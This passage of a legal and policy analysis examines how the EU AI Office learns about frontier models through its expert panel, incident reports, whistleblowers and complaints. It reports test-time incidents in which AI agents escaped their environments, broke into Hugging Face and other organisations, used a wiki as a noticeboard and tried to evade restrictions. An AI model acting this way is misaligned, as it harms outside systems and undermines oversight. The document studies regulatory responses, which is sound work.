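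The overall limit on other nationalities may have excluded more expertise. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to people from outside the EU and the EEA, so it might well have appointed more Americans, Britons or Canadians without the limit. Many of the people with experience of testing frontier models work in those countries. But a European who works at Oxford counts as European, so the panel can draw on foreign universities without using those 12 places.

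The specialists need 31 votes to approve an alert. Even if all 16 members who are the only ones from their country knew little about frontier models and abstained, which is surely too pessimistic, the other 44 could approve an alert with 13 votes to spare. The quotas would become a serious problem only if many of those 44 were also unsure.

A mixed panel may also have political advantages. An alert about an American company's model could lead to a dispute with Washington, and governments would find it harder to dismiss a warning from a panel with experts from every member state than one from a dozen specialists in London and California. Zenner is right that broad representation can't replace expertise, but the panel needs both because an alert has no effect unless the Commission acts on it.

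### Hearing about a model before release

The panel's greater weakness is that its members are outsiders. They can test a model thoroughly once it is public, but before then they usually know little more about it than other researchers do. Even ENISA waited months for access to Mythos, and an EU official said that this could happen again, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. A professor who wants to try an unreleased model has no official channel for requesting access.

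Panel members may learn about models through their professional contacts. According to the University of Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other members work at the same research centre there, and two more used to. Ten panel members belong to ELLIS, a network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Researchers in these networks meet developers' staff at conferences, share former students and read papers before publication. They may hear that a company's new training method works surprisingly well, or that a model's capabilities alarmed an outside tester.

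The Act allows the panel to use what its members hear from their contacts, because an alert can include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. But a company's employees and testers usually have to keep its secrets, so a member is more likely to hear a hint than to receive a test result. A contact's remark that a model is frightening isn't enough for an alert, which must describe the relevant facts. Members' contacts also overlap, so a rumour that reaches five members shouldn't be counted as five independent pieces of evidence.

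A hint that doesn't become an alert can still be useful, because a panel member can mention it to the Office, which would then know what to ask the company. If the model hasn't reached the market, the Office might still need a legal basis for its questions.

The panel can also warn the Office about a type of model before anyone knows of a particular one. Suppose researchers publish a method for training a strong hacking model with less compute than the notification threshold. The panel's experts on compute and cyberattacks could foresee such a model months before its release. The panel couldn't send an alert yet, because an alert has to concern a general-purpose AI model, not a method. But it could advise the Office to look for developers using the method or to lower the threshold.

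## Reports of serious incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without being asked. A report usually comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can come before a model's release if the model causes harm during testing, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

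Article 3(49), quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents and malfunctions of AI systems that result, "directly or indirectly", in any of four outcomes:

- someone dies or suffers serious damage to their health
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible
- somebody breaches duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm

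The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software and then shuts down a hospital with it, the model has probably led to the harm indirectly. Other words narrow the definition or leave it open, and DLA Piper notes that the Act defines many of the terms vaguely or not at all. For example, a company could say that a power cut that engineers repaired after two days was serious but not "irreversible".

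The definition also refers to AI systems, although Article 55 applies to providers of models. A model has no effect until software runs it, so the sensible reading is that the provider must report serious incidents in any system built on its model, including a customer's product.

The European Commission has explained what counts as a serious incident only for providers of high-risk AI systems, who report under Article 73. Its draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025, copy on an Italian site), mentions model providers' duty under Article 55 but doesn't cover it. For model providers, the Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template shows a company what to write in a report,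 but not which events are serious enough to report.

### Deadlines under the Code

The Act does not set a reporting deadline in days. Signatories of the Code accept the fixed deadlines in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which vary by type of harm.

| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
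| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of the model's weights | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the company only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. The Code allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances. A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, which authorities can often still contain while it is spreading.

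The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the incident happens. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's server on 1 March and the developer notices on 1 June. A report on 6 June would be on time, although it would reach the AI Office 97 days after the break-in.

The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for customers and users to report incidents. A company would therefore find it hard to explain why it had missed an attack reported in the newspapers. Nobody outside the company may notice a less visible break-in, though, in which case detection depends on how well the developer monitors its own agents.

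The Code and the Act also differ on cybersecurity breaches. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them, but Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't mention them, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence. A company could argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the harms in the Act. The Commission could reply that damaging servers harms property and that exposing personal data may infringe EU rules protecting fundamental rights. These replies are weaker if an agent gets into a system, looks around and leaves.

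### First, interim and final reports

In the first report, a signatory must give the following information, as far as it knows it:

- when the incident began and ended
- what harm resulted, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved, and what material is available about the model's role
- what the company has done or intends to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything

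If the company doesn't have some of this information yet, it must say so in the report. It must then send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must also report any patterns in its monitoring data that it can reasonably connect with the incident.

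For example, if a company learns on 1 March 2027 that its model helped someone permanently disable a power station, it must send a first report by 3 March and an interim report by 31 March. If the incident is resolved on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. The Office would know within two days which model was involved, but it might wait three and a half months for a full explanation of what went wrong.

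Companies can put several similar incidents in one report if the incidents occur within the reporting period. This saves paperwork, but the Office can't count reports to find out how many incidents there have been.

The Code's list also doesn't include the date the company became aware of its model's involvement. Without that date, the Office can't check whether the company met the deadline, so it may have to ask for it.

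Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is sensible, because otherwise companies would have a strong reason to decide that nothing serious had happened. But reporting doesn't give a company immunity, and the Commission can still ask whether the incident shows that the company tested or secured its models badly.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from taking high-risk actions, to find the limit of their abilities. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models got out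 of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected it independently and disclosed it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

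On 31 July, a senior Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo 2026, Reuters). OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, at most a day after it identified its agents and nine or ten days after the attack began.

The official might have meant an informal call before the formal report. But the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July, still within five days of OpenAI's discovery, that a notification had arrived. Arguably, OpenAI should have suspected its own models as soon as it could read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, but five days from that date would not have ended until 21 July. On the published dates, OpenAI seems to have met the Code's deadline.

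The Commission could have read about the attack several days earlier in Hugging Face's disclosure, but that disclosure didn't identify the model. OpenAI's report was valuable because it did. It also alerted the Commission to dangerous behaviour involving a model that was still unreleased, which incident reports rarely do.

### Anthropic and three organisations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The public therefore learned of the earliest events three to four months after they happened.

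The official's statement of 31 July shows that Anthropic told the Commission before its public disclosure, but it gives no date, so this could have been a day or several weeks earlier. It is also unclear when Anthropic noticed the breaches. If it found them in the last days of July, it could have met the Code's five-day deadline even for events in April. If it had known since the spring and waited until July to tell the Commission, it would have been months late.

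### Two OpenAI incidents from the spring

Two other cases became public in September, after outside researchers investigated them. In the first, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and to exploit security flaws in the site.

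Reuters revealed the case a few days before 7 September, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. On that day Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when it had arrived. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident before the press coverage or only because of it.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts this account, saying that OpenAI did not report the DseWiki incident. The published accounts don't settle which is correct. Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face, since the words EFE quotes don't specify which incident the report covered. But he also said that the Commission was examining it, which fits a newer report better.

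In the second case, independent researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report.

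The table sets out what the published accounts show about each case.

| Case | Events | Company learned of its models' role | Commission heard from the company | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Before the public disclosure, exact date unclear | 30 July |
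| OpenAI and DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | By 7 September according to EFE, but Euractiv says OpenAI didn't report it | Early September |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | Unclear | No formal report by 18 September | 11 September |

This uneven record is consistent with what Virkkunen said on 9 November. She complained that the reports gave no full picture, partly because companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. When journalists asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, she said yes, according to ECO. Her answer is true of the two cases from July, but it doesn't show that the companies had reported every incident.

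The Commission's follow-up questions also suggest gaps in the reporting. The Commission asked which models had caused the incidents and how the companies had responded. Under the Code, the first report on an incident should already contain this information, so either the reports left it out or the Commission was asking about incidents for which it had no report.

The final report on Hugging Face may also have been due by then. If the incident was resolved when OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, the Code's 60-day deadline was 19 September. If it remained unresolved, the Commission should have received an update every four weeks. No public evidence shows whether these later reports arrived.

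### Does the duty cover an unreleased model?

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, Küsters says the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. If so, OpenAI told the Commission about it voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, also describes the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office as voluntary disclosures.

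*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) takes the opposite view, that this incident is reportable under the Act, but warns that future ones may not be. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe, so its provider has to report serious incidents.

The second view seems stronger for Hugging Face, because the exemption no longer covered GPT-5.6 Sol once it was on the EU market, even if OpenAI was testing it alongside an unreleased model. However, the launch and the attack were close together. DW reported that GPT-5.6 had launched earlier in July, and the attack began on 11 July. If the model reached the EU market only after that weekend, OpenAI could argue that both models were unreleased when the attack took place.

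An incident involving only an unreleased model would be a harder case. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment and affects real systems. The Commission could argue that the test took place in real-world conditions once the model escaped. A company could answer that the Act uses "real-world conditions" for planned trials outside a laboratory, and that its own test was supposed to stay inside one. The company's answer fits the wording better, but it would strangely require a developer to report a planned trial that went wrong and not an unplanned escape.

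The Code offers its signatories a way around the problem. They promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, according to the Code's recitals. But the Code can't extend the Act, and the Commission can fine a company only under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and told the Commission about their July cases. The dispute matters more for companies that haven't signed, or that would rather not disclose an escape.

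### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, an AI agent might leave its test environment and reach a hospital's network, but stop before damaging anything. Article 3(49) covers only an event that "leads to" harm, so a company normally doesn't have to report a near miss. Under the Code, a report includes near misses only as data connected with an incident that did cause serious harm.

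Virkkunen said that companies always have to report any incident, according to Diário de Notícias, but the Act requires them to report only serious ones. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" quite narrowly, since it reported the attack on Hugging Face, apparently its worst known incident, but not the RubyGems case. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, nothing serious happened and it had nothing to report. The researchers say that OpenAI's agents looked for a way to exploit a flaw. Even if that is right, the case was a near miss as long as the agents did no serious damage, and OpenAI probably still had no duty to report it.

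The omission of near misses is a gap in the Act, because a near miss can reveal the same dangerous ability as a successful attack, but before anyone gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident and notes that this is consistent with the safety science literature.

The argument against compulsory reporting is that the AI Office could receive more reports of near misses than it can read. If a company ran a million agent tests a month and an agent tried to leave its environment in one in a thousand tests, the company would have to send 1,000 reports a month. A narrower rule would avoid this. Companies could report each case in which a model under test reached an outside system without permission, even if it did no harm there, and give only a monthly total of the attempts that the test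 environment blocked.

In mid-September, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. But the company still decides which cases to include.

### Harm outside the EU

Article 3(49) doesn't specify where the harm has to occur. The Hugging Face case had an obvious connection with Europe, because the company has offices in New York and Paris and an attack on its platform could affect users in many countries. It is less clear whether the article covers a case in which a model on sale in the EU helps someone disable a power station in Brazil.

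On a broad reading, a provider has to report a serious incident even if it happens outside the EU. The duty applies because the provider's model is on the EU market, and the definition of a serious incident sets no geographical limit for deaths or for harm to infrastructure, property or the environment. The report would also be useful, since someone could use the same model soon afterwards to attack a power station in Spain.

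On a narrow reading, the Act exists to protect people and the market in the EU, so harm elsewhere counts only if it also affects the EU. The definition partly supports this reading, because it refers to obligations under EU law when it mentions fundamental rights. A company could also argue that it can't be expected to report every serious accident worldwide to the AI Office.

The broad reading is more convincing. The reference to EU law applies only to fundamental rights, which suggests that lawmakers knew how to limit the definition and chose not to elsewhere. The Commission's position is unclear. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic what kinds of incidents had occurred in Europe, which could mean that it considers only incidents in Europe reportable, or that the reports it had received didn't say where the harm happened. The Code's list of required information doesn't mention location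 either. The Commission could add location to its form and publish guidance for model providers, as it has drafted for high-risk systems, without a change to the Act.

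## Whistleblowers, business customers and other outside sources

A provider's management controls most of what the AI Office reads about a model, including the notification and incident reports. Employees, customers, researchers and foreign governments can tell the Office things that management has left out or doesn't know. But few of these sources hear about a model before its release, and most of those that do are employees.

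### The whistleblower tool

The Office opened an online channel for insiders in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, and to people connected to the AI systems that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it.

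A whistleblower can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Unlike an anonymous letter, the tool lets the Office ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox, and the whistleblower can answer them without giving a name. If an employee writes only that the company "skipped the biology tests", the Office can ask which tests and which model version before it contacts the company.

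The Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen working days whether it can handle the case. It has three months to report on what it has done, or six in exceptional circumstances. For a report sent on Monday 1 March 2027, the first two deadlines would be 10 and 19 March, and the whistleblower should hear more around the start of June. These deadlines cover only what the Office tells the whistleblower. The company could release the model well before June, but the Office can question the company as soon as it has read the report.

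According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all the reports, and the Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports insiders at AI companies, gave the Office some advice on the channel and thinks well of it, but says it can't verify how the protections work in practice.

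The content of a report can also reveal who wrote it. If only six people saw a test result and the Commission asks the company for that result, the company will suspect one of the six. The Commission could hide its source by asking for all the results, or by sending the same question to several companies, but it would then have more material to review.

Insiders can offer early and specific knowledge. An engineer who reserves chips for a training run may know about the model before the company notifies the Commission. A tester knows which tests the company dropped, and someone in security may know about a break-in that never appeared in an incident report.

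By early December 2026, the Commission didn't appear to have published figures on how many people had used the tool. It was also unclear whether any report had led to a request for information.

### Protection against retaliation

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Commission says this protection starts on 2 August 2026, so for a little over eight months people could use the whistleblower tool but had to rely mainly on confidentiality for protection. AIWI founder Karl Koch argued that EU whistleblowing rules on product safety might already cover some AI concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. His argument could still matter to someone who lost their job after reporting a breach in May 2026.

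The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects whistleblowers who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach the Directive covers, even if they were mistaken. They can go to the authorities without first reporting inside the company, and they keep the protection if they reported anonymously and are later identified. The Directive also covers former employees and job applicants.

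An employer may not dismiss, demote or harass someone for making a report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an employer that takes action against a whistleblower has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. Remedies include reinstatement and full back pay.

The Directive also covers breaches that haven't happened yet but are "very likely to occur", so it can protect someone who reports before a release. Suppose an engineer learns in April that the company plans to launch a model in June without assessing whether it can carry out cyberattacks. The engineer can report this immediately, while the Office still has two months to act.

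Whistleblowers are in a weaker legal position if a model is dangerous but the company seems to have followed the rules. A company might run every test, find that its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and decide that its filters reduce the risk enough. An employee who disagrees would need reasonable grounds to believe that this judgement breached Article 55. The Office also welcomes reports about other activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as AIWI quotes it, but the Directive protects only people who report breaches.

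According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is also unclear whether whistleblower protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. A gap here would matter because the Office gets no Model Report on a model that stays inside the company, and may learn about it only from insiders.

A directive takes effect through national laws, so an employee in Dublin would normally rely on Irish law in an Irish court. All member states had adopted such laws by July 2025, but the Commission had found a year earlier that several needed improvement, including in their protection against retaliation. Article 87 also doesn't add the AI Act to the annex listing the laws the Directive covers. If a country copies that list into its own law, an employer might argue that the law doesn't protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

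Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, people who report to EU bodies qualify for protection under the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the AI Office's whistleblower tool, says protection is likely to be strongest for people who report to a national authority, but the Directive's wording doesn't support this. Reporting through a national authority also takes longer than reporting directly to the AI Office, and some national authorities don't accept anonymous reports.

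### Staff outside the EU

Many of the people who train and test the most capable models work in the United States. They can use the tool, but EU law generally won't protect them from their employers. Protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, regardless of the worker's citizenship.

| Employee | Protection under EU law |
|---|---|
| Works in Dublin under an Irish contract | Yes |
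| Works in San Francisco under an Irish contract | Yes |
| Works in Paris under a Californian contract | Probably |
| Works in San Francisco under a Californian contract | No |

Someone who works in Paris under a foreign contract is probably covered, but the guidance differs. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes people who work in the EU under a foreign contract, whereas AIWI mentions only contracts under EU law. The broader view seems right, since EU rules on cross-border contracts generally let employees keep the mandatory protections of the country where they usually work.

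An employee in California may have some protection under American law. AIWI says that the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, might apply if the information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. The employee would have to follow a separate procedure. The programme might cover a report that a company told investors its test environments were secure when it knew they weren't, but probably not a report that it notified the European Commission of a model a month late.

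For most American staff, then, anonymity is the main safeguard, and a carelessly worded question from the Office could identify them and lead to their dismissal. AIWI advises insiders to speak to a lawyer before they report. It also suggests that they start by reading Article 5 of the Act, but that article bans certain uses of AI, and Articles 52, 53 and 55 are much more likely to be relevant to someone at a model developer.

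### Complaints from business customers

A company that builds an AI system on somebody else's model is a "downstream provider". Under Article 89(2), it can complain to the Commission that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. In its complaint, it must:

- give the model provider's point of contact
- describe the relevant facts and name the provisions concerned
- explain why it believes the provider has breached them
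- explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider

The company emails a completed, signed form, and the European Commission encourages it to attach evidence. The Commission says it will examine the information, treat the complaint confidentially, and tell the company if the complaint is ineligible or outside the Office's remit, but it gives no deadline. Article 89 doesn't require the Commission to open an investigation or to explain why it hasn't.

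Customers can't complain anonymously, and confidentiality has limits. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the provider can get access to the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file. A small company whose only product runs on one provider's model will hesitate to complain about that provider. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies use the channel. As with the whistleblower tool, there were no public figures on its use by early December.

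An engineer at the small company might do better to use the whistleblower tool. The Directive covers information about an organisation that someone deals with through their work. That should include a supplier, although the Commission's page doesn't mention customers' staff. Its protection also extends, "where relevant", to the company the whistleblower works for. A company that complains in its own name isn't protected, because only individuals count as whistleblowers.

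Business customers can readily notice missing documentation, since the Act entitles them to some of it. They also see how a model behaves in ordinary work. For example, a company whose agent reads a million emails a month may find that the latest version of the model obeys instructions hidden in them, a fault that the provider's tests could easily have missed. Customers will find it harder to show that the provider assessed the risk badly, because they haven't seen the assessment.

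This information comes late because the channel accepts complaints only against providers that have placed the model on the EU market. A business that finds a dangerous fault in a preview version can't use the channel until the model is released there.

### Outsiders with no official form

The Office also has a general complaints form that any person or organisation can use. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers only AI systems under the Office's exclusive competence, and the Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

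This leaves out people who may have good evidence. The operator of DseWiki, the website that OpenAI's agents used as a noticeboard, could see what the agents were doing on its pages. But the operator couldn't have used any of the three channels to report a suspected breach of Article 55 unless it had some professional connection with OpenAI or had built a product on OpenAI's model. Most university researchers are in the same position.

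People who have no formal right to complain under the Act can still write to the Office, and the Office can act on what they send. But someone who sends an ordinary email gets no reference number and no promise of a reply. The Commission could fix this by accepting information about models through the general form, even from people with no formal right to complain.

### National authorities

National authorities supervise most AI systems, so they may notice a problem that appears in several products at once. If a recruitment tool in Spain and a tutoring program in Poland both start revealing users' personal data, the authorities may find that both products run on the same model. The products' makers might not know about each other, and the model's provider might have heard only that one customer had a software bug.

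Police and national cybersecurity agencies can add information about attacks. They may find evidence on a criminal's computer that shows which model the criminal used, even if it was a modified copy that the original developer can't monitor.

National authorities also receive reports from whistleblowers. The Directive requires the authorities to pass the information on to the relevant EU body "in due time", where EU or national law provides for this. The Office can therefore learn early about a concern that an employee reports to a national authority before a release. Apart from whistleblower reports, national authorities mostly see products that people already use.

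### AI security institutes in other countries

Apart from insiders, government institutes with early access to models are the most likely to know about a danger before release. The UK's institute had such access to Claude Mythos.

These institutes can learn things that a company's own report might not contain. They can give models from several companies the same tasks, so differences between the companies' methods don't distort the results. They may also have secret information about what hostile governments or criminal groups are trying to do, which would help them judge whether a model's ability is dangerous.

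It is hard for the AI Office to get these findings because the AI Act can't require a British or American agency to share its results, and the agency may have promised the company to keep them confidential. The AI Office belongs to an international network of such agencies that works on common testing methods, but membership doesn't appear to give it a right to other members' test results. The US government has also restricted foreign access to an American model before, so it might object to sharing a detailed report about one.

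Even so, a short conversation could be enough. If a British official suggested that the Office look closely at how a model handles industrial control systems, the Office could ask the company for its own results on that subject. It wouldn't need the British report or have to tell the company why it was asking.

### Researchers, compute estimates and the press

Independent researchers can look for problems that the company never considered or preferred not to publish. They usually have to wait for access to the model, although some find traces that agents leave on public websites, as they did with DseWiki. Researchers the company hires to test an unreleased model know more, and as contractors they can use the whistleblower tool.

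Outside groups, such as Epoch AI, estimate how much compute companies used to train their models. These estimates can suggest that a company failed to notify the Commission of a model, or that the figure in its notification is too low. The estimates are very uncertain if the company hasn't published the number of parameters and training tokens. Suppose a group estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true figure could be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so the model might not have crossed the threshold of 10^25. With an estimate of 5 × 10^26 and the same margin, even the lowest figure would be about 17 times the threshold.

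Either estimate would give the AI Office reason to question the company, but neither is likely to exist before the model is public. Construction permits and satellite pictures may reveal a large new data centre earlier, but they do not show what the company will train there.

Journalists have already told the Commission about incidents that the companies hadn't told it about. They can also learn about an unreleased model, usually from an insider. But the Directive protects employees who go to the press only under certain conditions, for instance if they have already reported the breach and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. Someone who finds out on Friday that a company will release a dangerous model on Monday might meet the second condition, though national laws differ on this. The company will also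 read the article, and can start preparing its answers before the Office sends any questions.

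## What the AI Office can know before a model is released

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and METR found in early 2026 that the best models inside AI companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Pistillo (2025, updated May 2026) cites both figures in his commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and asks whether the Act applies before release. If it doesn't, a company can refuse to answer the AI Office's questions until it releases the model.

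### The argument that the Act doesn't apply yet

Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it includes only placing on the market. "Putting into service" covers supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU, so lawmakers seem to have included the internal use of systems but not of models.

Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) support this reading, since both exclude research and development before release. Article 3(3) also supports it, because it defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. A company that has released nothing could say it isn't a provider yet.

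Pistillo sets out much of this argument as an objection but doesn't accept it. Nobody appears to have publicly defended the whole argument. Küsters relied on Article 2(8) alone when he concluded that the attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside the reporting rules.

### Models on their way to the market

The European Commission takes the opposite view, at least for models that a company intends to sell in the EU. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. Article 55 supports this view because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. A duty to protect a model that began only at release would come too late if criminals stole the model during training.

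The European Commission also says that the duties for models with systemic risk apply as soon as a model meets the condition for that classification, even if months of training remain. A model normally meets the condition when its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's reading seems better for a model that the company plans to sell in the EU. The company could reply that Article 55 specifies which risks to assess but not when, so the risks of development could be assessed shortly before release. That fits the wording but makes little sense, because by then it would be too late to prevent any harm during training.

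The Commission hasn't explained in much detail how that reading works. Orrick points out that the questions and answers published with the Code of Practice included a promise to clarify how the duties apply during development, but the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

The guidelines require technical documentation for each model "placed on the market", but they require risk assessment throughout the model's lifecycle. This suggests that the Office has a stronger claim before release to see a company's risk assessment than its Annex XI documentation.

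### Models that stay inside the company

The Commission's argument is weaker if a company never intends to sell the model. Pistillo thinks the Act can still apply, and his most persuasive argument has three steps:

1. The company builds the model into an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to its software and chips.
2. Employees in the EU start using the agent, so the company has put a system into service for its own use.
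3. Under Recital 97, a model inside a system that its provider has put into service counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply.

The recital's exception for purely internal processes may not help the company. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because the European Union's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* says the relevant obligations should "always" apply to them.

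The European Commission takes a less sweeping position in its later FAQ. It says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Using a model to screen the company's job applicants would count, and using one to keep its commercial chatbot running probably would too. A model that only helps researchers design the next model is harder to classify.

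Much of this depends on a recital, which is a weak legal basis. Pistillo cites a 1989 Court of Justice judgment saying that a recital may help interpret a rule, but the same sentence of the judgment adds that a recital can't itself be a rule. A company could argue that Article 2(1) omits the internal use of models and that Recital 97 can't add it.

The Act's geographic scope is another problem. If only employees in San Francisco use the agent, the company hasn't put it into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign companies if somebody uses their system's output in the EU, for example if an American developer shares its agent's research results with staff in Paris. But that provision mentions only AI systems, and it is doubtful whether it also covers the model.

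It can also be hard to tell a model from a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found the boundary ambiguous after screening 896 records of academic papers and reviewing more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface.

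Under that definition, almost any employee who uses a model is using a system, which supports Pistillo's argument. But anyone who tests the model is also using a system, and the Act exempts testing before release. A sensible dividing line would be whether people use the system for its intended purpose, such as writing code, or only test it.

A company might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. He borrows a test from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and counts work on scaling up production as product-oriented.

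By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train with a hidden flaw, to see whether they can detect it, would be exempt, but an agent that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not. Pistillo admits that scale is an uncertain guide, since a scientific project can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider. The requirement of a "sole" purpose is probably more useful, because a company that uses a model for research in June and sells it in September will struggle to claim that it built the model only for science.

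Pistillo calls the whole question open. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of his analysis, contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly covers the internal use of frontier models. The Commission would have a good case if European staff used a model with systemic risk to run a commercial service, but a poor one if a few researchers in California used the model to build its successor, even though the second use may be more dangerous.

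### Models withheld from the EU

A company that offers a model only in the United States and doesn't let its European staff use it has no duties for that model under any of these readings. The model can still cause harm in Europe, for example if an American customer uses it to attack a European hospital.

A model can also reach the EU through another company's product. According to Orrick, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU, including from products that others build for the EU market, the Commission may treat the company that brings the model in as its provider. If a start-up in Lisbon built a product on such a model in breach of the licence, it would have to notify the Commission of the model's training compute and assess the model's risks. But it could only guess the compute and might be able to use the model only through an interface, so it could not answer the Office's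 questions.

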